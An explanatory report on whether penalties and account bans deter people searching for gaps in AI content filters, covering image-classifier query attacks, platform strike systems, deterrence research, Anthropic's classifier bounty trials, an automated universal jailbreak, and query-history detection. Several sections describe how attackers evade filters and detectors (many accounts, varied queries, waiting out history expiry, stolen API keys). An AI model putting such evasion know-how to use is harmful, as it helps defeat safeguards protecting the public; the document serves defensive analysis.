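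In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise attack research in general for assuming that attackers have unlimited, unmonitored access. They argue that this assumption has also distorted work on defences. All 31 defences against such attacks in a widely available IBM toolkit either filter the inputs or make the model more accurate. A company can also monitor who is sending queries and block those users, and Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers should count this as a defence.

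There is a reasonable case for the older assumption. Eykholt and colleagues quote an influential paper in which Athalye and others argue that it makes little sense to limit an attacker artificially to a few thousand attempts. A defence that survives unlimited attempts will also survive limited ones, and a limit that looks safe today may not be safe against a more efficient attack. The fall from over 100,000 queries to a few dozen supports this concern. An attack that needs only 39 queries can draw at most 39 flags. At seven flags per account, it would need at most six accounts, compared with 12 for the redesigned RayS, although the two attacks faced different classifiers and different limits on how much they could change the picture.

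Monitoring could make the flag-saving searches less attractive. A step-by-step search may send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, the kind of pattern that query-history detection is designed to catch. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such systems and considered only a platform that counts flags and bans users who collect too many.

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for a picture that fools a substitute model of their own, then submits only the finished picture to the real one, hoping it will fool that too. The search itself draws no flags from the platform, so a penalty for flags doesn't make it harder. Debenedetti and colleagues note that these attacks succeed less often because they aren't tailored to the target. Training the substitute on the target's outputs can make the two more similar, but collecting those outputs requires queries that the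 target will flag.

Two differences between pictures and text have opposite effects on how well a penalty for flagged queries would deter someone probing a language model's filter. Text has no ordered line to search along, so the attacker may find it harder to avoid the penalty by replacing flagged queries with allowed ones. But the image attacks described here have to start again for each new picture, incurring new penalties each time, whereas an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for many harmful requests. A penalty that makes it pointless to sneak one indecent photograph past a filter may therefore not deter a search for a universal jailbreak.

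## Social media strikes: what research on deterrence finds

The account estimates in the image experiments are based on a Facebook rule that imposes a one-day block after seven violations. The block is one step in a strike system, in which each recorded violation brings an account closer to a heavier penalty. Companies that run these systems hope most people will stop well before the last step. Criminologists have studied for decades when the threat of punishment has this effect.

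### How strike systems work

Google gives strikes to advertisers who repeatedly break any of 15 policies covering subjects such as guns, tobacco, clickbait and personal loans. According to Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations*, the first violation brings only an email warning. If the advertiser breaks the same policy again, the account gets its first strike and can't run ads for three days. A second strike within 90 days of the first stops the ads for seven days. A third within 90 days of the second leads to suspension.

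To end either of the first two holds, an advertiser has to fix the ads and complete a form confirming that they understand the policy and know that opening extra accounts to get around enforcement is forbidden. They can appeal instead, and if they win, Google removes the strike and lifts the hold at once. An advertiser who creates new violating ads during a hold gets another strike.

Google's *Piloting a new 'strikes' system to address repeat ad policy violations* explains that strikes expire after 90 days. After the initial warning, an advertiser who broke the same policy every 91 days would apparently only ever get first strikes. Four violations a year would leave them without ads for a total of 12 days.

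Facebook allows more violations before it stops a user from posting. The table compares Facebook's steps, as listed in Meta's *Restricting accounts*, with those of Google Ads and YouTube.

| Violation | Google Ads (same policy) | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| 2nd | No ads for 3 days | No posting for 1 week | Limits on some features, such as posting in groups |
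| 3rd | No ads for 7 days | No posting for 2 weeks | As above |
| 4th | Suspension | Possible removal | As above |
| 7th | | | No posting for 1 day |
| 8th | | | No posting for 3 days |
| 9th | | | No posting for 7 days |
| 10th and later | | | No posting for 30 days |
| Strikes expire after | 90 days | 90 days | 1 year |

These steps apply to ordinary violations, and all three companies can remove an account much sooner for severe ones. Meta says it will disable accounts that keep breaking the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions, but it doesn't say how many.

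According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company also ignores posts more than 90 days old for most violations, and may count several posts removed at once as a single strike. Without such rules, a user could go from a clean record to a 30-day block in an afternoon if a new filter searched their old posts.

YouTube offers people who get a warning a short course on the policy they broke. If they complete it and don't break the same policy in the next 90 days, the warning expires. If they break a different policy after the course, they get another warning instead of a strike. YouTube may stop repeat offenders from taking the course.

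### Being caught matters more than the size of the penalty

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of a penalty raises the expected penalty as much as doubling its size, but real offenders seem to respond much more to a change in the chance. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in a 2013 essay, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary of it, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the chance of being caught deters people far more than even very harsh punishment, and lengthening already long prison sentences has a very modest effect at best. One reason is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

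*Deterrence*, a later chapter by Nagin, describes the studies behind this conclusion. Klick and Tabarrok found that crime fell in the centre of Washington, D.C., during terror alerts, when police presence seems to have risen by about 50%. The alerts had nothing to do with local crime, so the extra police probably caused the drop. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd had police roughly double their patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

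The evidence that harsher penalties deter crime is weaker. When Richmond, Virginia, began sending gun cases to federal courts, which imposed much longer sentences, Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent deterrent effect. Lee and McCrary found almost no sudden drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts. Ignorance of the law can't fully explain such results. When young men in a national survey reached adulthood, their estimate of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points, but Hjalmarsson found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

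California's "three strikes" law is the closest of these cases to a platform's strike system. A third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had stood trial for a second strike but been convicted of a lesser crime. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group with two strikes. Both groups were free to offend, so the difference reflects deterrence rather than imprisonment. But Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have.

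A penalty still has to be unpleasant. In a randomized trial on people who owed court fines, Weisburd and colleagues found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that a short sentence deters people and that each additional year adds less deterrence. If strikes work the same way, going from no penalty to a three-day hold may change behaviour more than going from a seven-day hold to a 30-day one.

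A criminal penalty requires an arrest, then a prosecution, a conviction and a sentence, each with its own probability. Nagin cautions that the evidence that certainty deters is almost entirely about the probability of arrest. For a filter, the equivalent of an arrest is the flag, and a strike or ban comes later. An arrest can harm a person even if no penalty follows, because friends, family and employers may find out. A person whose request an AI model refuses in private loses no reputation, so a flag with no further consequence probably deters less than an arrest does.

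*Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), a piece by two researchers about their book on punishment, disputes the ranking of certainty above severity because most studies miss how certainty, severity and speed interact. The trial on court fines illustrates the point, since the threat was certain and imminent but was also a threat of jail. A reprimand that was just as certain and immediate might have persuaded nobody to pay.

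### How much speed matters

The speed of a punishment is how soon it follows the offence. Tyler (2024), reviewing the research, ranks speed second as a deterrent, behind the likelihood of punishment and ahead of its severity. Nagin is less confident. Researchers have studied speed much less than the other two, and its effect is unclear even in theory. People would rather pay a fine later than sooner, but someone facing another kind of punishment might reasonably want to get it over with.

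The best-known attempt to use speed is Project HOPE, a probation programme that began in Hawaii in the mid-2000s and punished each violation with an immediate but short stay in jail. Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) combined 24 evaluations of such programmes in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*. They found a statistically significant but very small reduction in reoffending, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify funding the programmes for that purpose. Because these programmes made punishment both faster and more certain, the result is also a reason not to expect much from certainty when people have already offended repeatedly.

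Penalizing users quickly can make enforcement harder. Until 2023, Facebook resorted quickly to 30-day blocks. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), Meta's vice president of content policy, wrote that these blocks made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. This is probably because a user who can't post for a month also can't commit the further violations that would get the account removed. An AI company that suspends an account at the first flag could lose evidence in the same way.

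### Doing less or hiding better

People who fear punishment don't always stop offending. A driver may slow down only near speed cameras, for example. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes these offenders as changing their behaviour to make detection and punishment less likely.

The term covers two responses that have very different consequences for a company with a filter. A penalty might lead a user who would have sent ten harmful requests to send five, which halves the problem. Or the user might still send all ten but word them so that the filter flags only five, which halves the number of flags and makes the remaining requests harder to find. The company's records would look the same in both cases. The redesigned image attacks were purely the second response, since they drew fewer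 flags and usually used more queries.

### Warning Twitter users about suspension

In a 2020 randomized experiment, *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested how the threat of suspension affects Twitter users who haven't yet been suspended. They saved the follower lists of 5,754 recently created accounts that had posted hateful language, then waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. Within two weeks it had suspended 59. From the followers of 27 suspended users, the researchers selected 4,327 who had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets.

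The researchers randomly assigned these Twitter users to a control group or to one of six warnings. Each warning was a public tweet from an account with about 100 followers. It told the recipient that someone they followed had been suspended, apparently for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them.

Before the experiment, about 7% of the average participant's tweets contained a hateful term. A warning reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points, or about a tenth, in the following week. For someone who posted eight times a day, the average in the study, that would mean a drop of less than half a tweet from about four hateful tweets a week. The researchers found no effect over a month.

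The most effective message politely acknowledged the recipient's right to self-expression before mentioning suspension. It reduced hateful language by 15% to 20%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). The message that stressed what a user would lose by being suspended worked least well, and neither of its two versions had a statistically significant effect. The differences between messages were small, however, and the results did not statistically support any of the researchers' predictions about which version would work better.

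Yildirim and colleagues therefore suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than frightening them. They point to a separate test in which Twitter asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. About a third reviewed the reply or decided not to send it, although the prompt, as described, threatened no penalty.

The experiment counted words from a fixed list, so it can't fully separate people who became less hateful from people who hid it better, for example by switching to an insult that wasn't on the list. The warnings also came from strangers. An official warning from Twitter might have had a larger effect or provoked a backlash, though the researchers saw no sign of a backlash to theirs. They had expected anonymous users, who are harder to hold responsible, to care less about the warnings, but found no evidence of this.

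### What the platforms' own figures show

In 2023, Meta changed Facebook's penalties so that blocks on posting typically began at the seventh violation. In support of the change, Bickert reported that nearly 80% of users with a low number of strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. She took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* (2019) reported that 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second, and the company offered this as proof that strikes work.

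Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so neither shows what would have happened without the warning or strike. Suppose warnings have no effect and people break a rule by accident once a year on average, at random times. About 85% of them would still get through any given 60-day period without a violation, which is slightly better than Meta's result.

The figures are better evidence about who gets strikes. Most people with one or two do not go on to get many more, so a company that penalizes early violations heavily will mostly punish people who would have caused little further trouble. Some of them did nothing wrong. In Bickert's example, a user about to take a friend to dinner jokes, "I'm on my way to kidnap you," and the system flags the post as a threat.

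Meta did not expect the gentler penalties to noticeably increase the amount of forbidden material on Facebook, because it would keep removing it. Penalties matter mainly for the minority who try again, both on Facebook and with AI filters. Bickert describes that minority on Facebook as determined to post violating content whatever the rules are.

### Warning intruders on decoy computers

People who break into computers are a better comparison for that minority. In three studies at large American universities, researchers set up decoy computers and showed a warning to some of the intruders. The decoys let an intruder in only after a set number of failed password attempts, between 150 and 200 in one study. All the participants had therefore kept trying through many refusals, probably with the help of a program.

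*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments, one with 86 decoy computers and 1,058 intrusions and one with 502 decoys and 3,768 intrusions. The warning in the first experiment said that unauthorized users faced criminal and civil penalties, that the system recorded their activity, and that the institution might pass evidence to the police. Intruders who saw a warning made shorter visits, but they were no more likely to leave immediately and came back just as often as those who saw none.

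The other two studies found even less effect. CrimeSolutions describes one by Wilson and colleagues, in which intruders broke into 660 decoys. Some saw a shorter message, saying only that the system was under continuous surveillance. The message had no significant effect on whether intruders entered commands on their first visit or came back. Testa and colleagues used 502 decoys, possibly the same ones as in the second experiment by Maimon and colleagues, and found that a warning did not significantly affect whether intruders looked through the files or changed who could access them. CrimeSolutions rates warning banners "Ineffective".

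Shorter visits may mean that intruders did less damage, or only that they worked faster. The warnings were also not enforced. Intruders could use a decoy for 30 days even if they ignored the banner, so anyone who came back had already learned that there was no penalty. A company that follows its warnings with real suspensions might deter more intruders, though it might do worse against less typical ones. Maimon told START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, that the findings should apply to most computers but not to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

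### Would strikes deter people who probe AI filters?

None of these trials tested whether penalties on a chatbot deter anyone, so applying the results to AI filters is an extrapolation. An AI company could test this directly by warning a random subset of users after their first flag and comparing what they do next with what unwarned users do. The company would need to review a sample of the requests its filter allowed as well as count later flags, because users who learned to disguise their requests would otherwise look like users who had stopped.

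The evidence applies most directly to casual rule-testers, such as someone who asks for bomb instructions to see what the chatbot will do. They resemble the Twitter users and most people with a first strike. A polite explanation would probably have the same small deterrent effect on them as a threat, and that effect may fade within weeks. Many would not have tried again anyway, so a company would gain little extra deterrence by banning them after one or two flags.

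The operator of an automated search may fear punishment, though the program that sends the requests does not. The criminals in Nagin's review may know little about the sentence for a particular crime, but the operator can read the published rules, count flags and estimate the consequences of each one. This is close to how the calculating offender in Becker's model behaves. The finding that harsher penalties add little deterrence may therefore apply less to automated searches than to street crime, provided that losing an account is a serious loss for the operator.

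It may also be harder to make it more certain that someone searching for gaps in a filter will be caught. A filter checks every request, which no police force can do, and it will catch crude attempts almost every time. But this person is looking for requests that the filter doesn't catch, and each one they find lowers their chance of being flagged.

The decoy experiments are the most relevant evidence on committed criminals, and they give little reason to expect a warning alone to end a search. Penalties would have to work by removing accounts, causing delay or leaving evidence for investigators.

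Searchers can also learn from a visible penalty how much they can get away with. Under Facebook's published rules, an account can collect six ordinary strikes in a year without losing the ability to post. Someone with 50 accounts could in principle collect 300, if Meta didn't connect the accounts. Keeping the rules secret helps only a little, because a searcher can sacrifice one account to find the limit. If a company bans every account at its tenth flag, the searcher loses one account and then stops at nine flags on each of the others. With 100 more accounts, that allows 900 flags.

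The company could instead set a random limit for each account, between five and 15 flags. A searcher who wanted to avoid all further bans would then have to stop at four, which reduces the total from 900 to 400. But an honest user could lose an account after five false positives while another kept theirs after 14, and neither could tell how close they were to a ban. Meta, by contrast, put more effort into explaining violations in 2023, on the grounds that explanations do more to prevent repeat offences than quick restrictions. Google publishes its rules, but its warnings and strikes still confuse many legitimate businesses, according to *Google Ads’ three-strikes system*, Search Engine Land's guide for advertisers.

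## Anthropic's classifier trials: how many attempts a break takes when refusals are free

Anthropic's trials of its Constitutional Classifiers come close to measuring how long a filter withstands attack when the company bans nobody, which helps in judging how much protection bans add. The company offered people money to break the filter and counted the hours and attempts they spent.

### How the classifiers learn what to block

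The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what the filter should allow and block. In an example from Anthropic, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers of both kinds. The classifiers train on these samples, on versions of them that are in other languages or imitate known jailbreaks, and on harmless requests from contractors, which help to prevent false positives. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new samples.

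Checking an answer is harder than checking a request because the classifier has to decide before the answer is complete. The classifier described in *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest users, so each trial tests the filter at only one level of strictness.

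In one test, Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts were fixed in advance, so Anthropic also needed human attackers, who can reword a refused prompt and try again.

### What changed in January 2026

The newer system described by Cunningham and colleagues saves most of its computation in the first check. A language model produces numbers called activations as it processes a conversation. The first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for how harmful the exchange seems. The model produces the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system based its final decision on both scores.

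Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate for harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The drop in refusals is less certain than the savings. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests in its first week. The final design refused about a third less often than that, and two intermediate designs refused less often still, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

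### The public trial of February 2025

In Anthropic's first trial, which lasted two months, invited participants tried to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the true figure could be as low as about 3,200. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. The filter's setting was too strict for normal use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

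From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could attack a less strict version by trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and passed it if the two shared enough details. Two days into the trial, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

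Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic decided that one had found a universal jailbreak, another a borderline case, and that the other two had not met its criteria. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The usual figures for this trial cover only the 339 participants who passed at least one question. They had more than 300,000 chats with the system in about 3,700 hours. All 13,960 users together had more than 800,000 chats in over 10,000 hours. Both counts work out to about 80 chats an hour. The single universal jailbreak therefore took at least 300,000 attempts by the group as a whole, or 800,000 including people who never passed the first question. Many of those people may have been curious visitors who soon gave up.

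Each successful participant needed far fewer attempts than all participants made combined. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four who succeeded spent at least 33 hours on the task, and 50 on average. At 81 chats an hour, 50 hours is about 4,000 chats. The other 335 participants failed, some perhaps after as many attempts, so 4,000 may not usually be enough.

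### The later trial

The trial of the January 2026 system was less open. It was part of a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic had made the programme invite-only so that it could reply quickly to submissions (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025).

Participants tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $35,000, with larger rewards for attacks that worked on more questions or produced more detailed answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

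Participants made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly 114 an hour. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues report three other trials scored in the same way. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability |
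|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | about 113,000 |
| Two classifiers, a cheap one and a better one | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 |
| January 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | about 198,000 |

The last figure is based on a single vulnerability. If the January 2026 system were only as strong as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce no more than one vulnerability about half the time. At the older design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards after the second trial in the table. The new system is probably stronger than the older design, but the trial was too small to show that it is stronger than the version just before it.

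A trial's results also depend on who takes part. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Whether participants could be banned

Anthropic's descriptions of the trials mention no penalty for refused requests, and the way it counted participants makes a penalty very unlikely. In the first invited trial, people counted as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. For the later trials, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude anyone using the programme for something else. The 198,000 attempts must therefore include more than 9,900 refusals. Banning people for refusals would have removed the participants who were doing what Anthropic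 had asked.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the public demo. It writes in its account of the trial that in real use it could monitor users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and fix any gap they had found.

In the later trial, participants used a special version of the model that consumed no credits, so they paid nothing for an attempt and nothing extra if it was flagged. Each attempt still took time, worth about 62 cents to someone who values an hour at $50 and works at 81 chats an hour.

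Ordinary customers have more to lose, because their accounts can be banned. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for many kinds of violation, not only attacks on the filter.

### When a program makes the attempts

A program can keep trying without anyone spending time on each attempt. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers and for the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The search cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries for Anthropic's classifiers, and cost about $210 and took about 800,000 queries for OpenAI's filter. It used accounts that were exempt from bans.

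Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent in the search against Anthropic's filter and about half that in the search against OpenAI's. Each attempt would cost the person who values an hour at $50 more than 1,000 times as much.

The program used 660,000 queries to get past Anthropic's filter, more than twice the number of chats the 339 participants had used in the public trial, although the filters may not have been identical. A person making 81 attempts an hour would need over 8,000 hours to send that many queries, which is about four years of full-time work.

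The $330 doesn't include the work of designing the search, which took the institute months of research and development. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. If such a researcher costs $15,000 a month, three months of work would cost $45,000, more than 100 times the price of the queries. But someone who already has a working program can run it again for little more than the query fees, unless the companies find a way to stop it.

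Both companies confirmed the results. Anthropic knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its classifiers when the attacker could see only whether each request was blocked. It agreed that the jailbreak would have counted as universal under its bounty programme. OpenAI knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten its GPT-5 input filter without starting from a human-written attack. Both companies have developed countermeasures and are testing them with the institute.

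In partial defence of the classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute noted that they are meant to resist less skilled attackers, who may have less time, send fewer queries and struggle to build an automated search program. The human trials are better evidence about those attackers than the automated search is.

### What the trials leave out

Some features of the trials made an attacker's work easier than it would be in practice. Participants in the public trial learned from a grader when an answer was good enough, and the successful ones needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question alone. A real attacker would have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether they worked. Participants could also see that the filter had blocked them, whereas for a time in June 2026 some users of Claude Fable 5 got weaker help and were not told.

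Attackers also benefited from a filter that did not change. In a test of how quickly it could repair one, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. The company trained the classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of an earlier trial, which reduced the success rate of attacks from the second half from 11% to 0.53%. The repair also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so honest biologists would have had more of their questions blocked.

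Even a very good fix leaves gaps that a persistent attacker might find. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That percentage doesn't measure how the filter performs against someone who keeps trying after a refusal.

Other features of the trials may have made the filter look stronger than it was. The public trial's prizes came to about $15 per hour of participants' time, and most of the 339 participants earned nothing, so people with a stronger motive might have tried harder. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed in May 2025 were smaller than those in the public trial and aimed for fewer false positives, either of which could make them easier to beat. Counting only universal jailbreaks also hides smaller failures.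 All 339 participants got an answer to at least one question about chemical weapons, which might be enough for someone who needs only one piece of information.

Specialists can work faster. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the UK institute's team took about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. That is a large improvement, but seven hours is still much less than the 50 hours that successful participants in Anthropic's public trial needed on average, and the team had broken every model it had tested. The comparison is rough because the models and questions were different.

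### What bans would add

A trial without bans tests only the filter, so it may understate the protection of a service that also bans accounts. The UK institute acknowledged that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on standard accounts, and it advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across many queries.

If the filter flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed an account after every 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts. Replacing them would add $33,000 to the $330 query bill at $10 per account, but only $330 at ten cents per account, which would keep the search cheap. The flag rate and the ban rule are invented, but under any such rule the price of an account largely determines how much protection the bans provide.

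Bans would do less to stop a skilled person. Under the same assumptions, someone who succeeds after 4,000 chats would lose 20 accounts, at a cost of $200. Their 50 hours of work, at $50 an hour, would cost $2,500. A ban rule that makes the automated search about 100 times as expensive would therefore raise this person's costs by only 8%, not counting the time spent setting up accounts.

There is a good argument against relying on bans at all, because a filter that is weak against repeated attempts remains weak if accounts are cheap. An attacker may also search with a stolen API key, a code that lets software use a customer's account, and the customer may be banned instead. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and is particularly concerned about those from organisations that are exempt from the classifiers.

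Not everyone who uses a jailbreak has to search for one. In May 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. On those days, an attacker could copy a working jailbreak without making thousands of failed attempts. The real-time filter would raise few flags, so Anthropic would probably never ban the attacker based on those flags. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers after the conversation to look for jailbreaks that the real-time filter missed.

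## Query-history detection: recognising a search from many requests

To penalise people who search for gaps in its filter, a company must first tell them apart from other users. One flagged query may be an accident, but thousands of near-copies of one request, as in the UK institute's automated search, have few innocent explanations. Query-history detection, also called stateful detection, records past queries and looks for such patterns.

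The query history can include allowed queries as well as flagged ones, so it may reveal a step-by-step search that draws few flags. Eykholt and colleagues argue that most attacks on image classifiers look so unlike normal use during their search phase that simple detection could stop them early.

### Comparing each picture with earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that keeps a history for each account. A neural network turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the company cancels the account.

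The detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of an ordinary collection of small photographs. The Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce one altered picture and set off the detector 288 times. Another attack, NES, needed about 325,000 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks averaged about 51 queries per detection. Since the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for its comparison, it caught each new account almost as soon as it could.

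Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own detector by altering each picture before sending it, so that the queries looked less alike but the classifier usually gave the same answer. The most successful version triggered 97 detections on average, so an attacker would still have needed about 97 accounts for one picture. Another approach triggered 82 detections but succeeded only 14% of the time.

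An attacker with a single account could instead wait for the history to expire. If the company keeps queries for 100 hours and the attacker waits that long before each of the 97 detections, attacking one picture takes more than a year.

An attacker who is banned immediately also learns which query triggered the ban. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban so that the attacker can't easily work out which queries the detector treats as similar. In one version, the delay allows at most 10% more queries per account, which would reduce the number of accounts the attacker needs from 97 to about 88.

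### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

A replacement account starts with an empty query history. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested the earlier detector against attackers who continued after each detection. The detector flagged less than 2% of their queries, and between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded.

Their own system, Blacklight, compares each picture with recent queries from every account. It works in three steps:

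1. It rounds the colour values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
2. It cuts the picture into overlapping strips and turns each strip into a hash, a code that nobody can practically turn back into the original. A secret ingredient prevents outsiders from predicting the hashes.
3. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint and flags the picture if more than 25 match those of an earlier one.

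Blacklight detected all five attacks that Li and colleagues tried on each of four image classifiers. It usually needed between two and seven queries to detect an attack, but up to 48 for the Boundary Attack. Its false positive rate was below 0.1%.

Li and colleagues refuse matching queries but leave the accounts open. They argue that banning accounts would make each false positive more harmful and would not stop attackers who have many accounts. With these refusals in place, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Refusal alone can therefore stop a search if the detector recognises nearly every query, but a detector that recognises only a few has to impose a heavy penalty for each detection.

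The company can erase the fingerprints every day to save space. An attacker who stopped at each refusal and resumed after the next daily erasure would need about three years to complete even the fastest of the five attacks.

More efficient attacks leave less evidence because they use fewer queries. Li and colleagues simulated such attacks by deleting most of the queries from recorded ones. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of each type of attack. With ten left, the rate ranged from 31% to 100% depending on the type. The 39-query attack of 2026 falls between these lengths, although it may search differently from the recorded ones.

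Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* that searchers who adapt to query-history detectors can often avoid them.

### The trade-off with false positives

A detector that matches similar queries can't catch every search without disturbing honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well it can do. In their simplest case, the detector rounds each query and flags it if the result equals that of an earlier one. The limit is then:

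detection rate ≤ 1 − *E* × (1 − *F*)

Here *F* is the false positive rate, and *E* is the chance that the attacker's random change moves a typical query far enough to escape a match. If *E* is 60% and the company accepts false positives on 1% of queries, it can detect at most about 41% of the altered queries. Accepting 20% would raise the limit only to 52%. If the attacker makes larger changes and *E* rises to 80%, the limit at 1% false positives drops to about 21%.

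Hooda and colleagues proved a similar limit for a broader class of detectors. They also tested Blacklight and another detector on collections of up to a million images. Catching more altered queries always meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's queries became more varied.

The limit applies to each altered query separately, but a search contains many queries, so a detector still has many chances to notice it. If each query had an independent 40% chance of detection, only about 8% of searches would get five queries through unnoticed. Varying the queries also makes the answers less useful to the attacker. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the attacks on Blacklight, the highest noise level made every attack fail, and Blacklight detected all the attacks that succeeded at lower levels.

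### What to compare between text requests

Fingerprints like Blacklight's originally came from work on text, where they helped to find plagiarism and spam. They can reveal copied passages, but rewording a request changes most of its hashes. A company that wants to recognise a search through a language model's filter has to use other signals:

- Meaning: a model can turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings.
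- Timing: hundreds of evenly spaced requests overnight suggest a program, though many honest businesses also send requests automatically.
- Share of flags: a high share is suspicious but, as with the image attacks, a low one proves little.
- Shared details: accounts that use the same payment card or device may belong to one person. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, list payment methods, devices, login tokens and internet addresses as harder to spread across accounts than user IDs.

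Most published tests of such monitors cover a related attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless and combines the answers. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes how every message can stay below the filter's threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. Someone looking for filter gaps tends to repeat similar requests and get refused, so a crude search is probably easier to recognise than a well-split task, though a careful search may not be.

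### Adding up weak evidence

A sequential test collects evidence from one request after another until there is enough to raise an alarm. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a version from the 1950s called the cumulative sum to detect jailbreaks that build up over several messages. It starts with a risk score for each message and updates a running total:

new total = old total + log-odds of the score − average log-odds in harmless conversations

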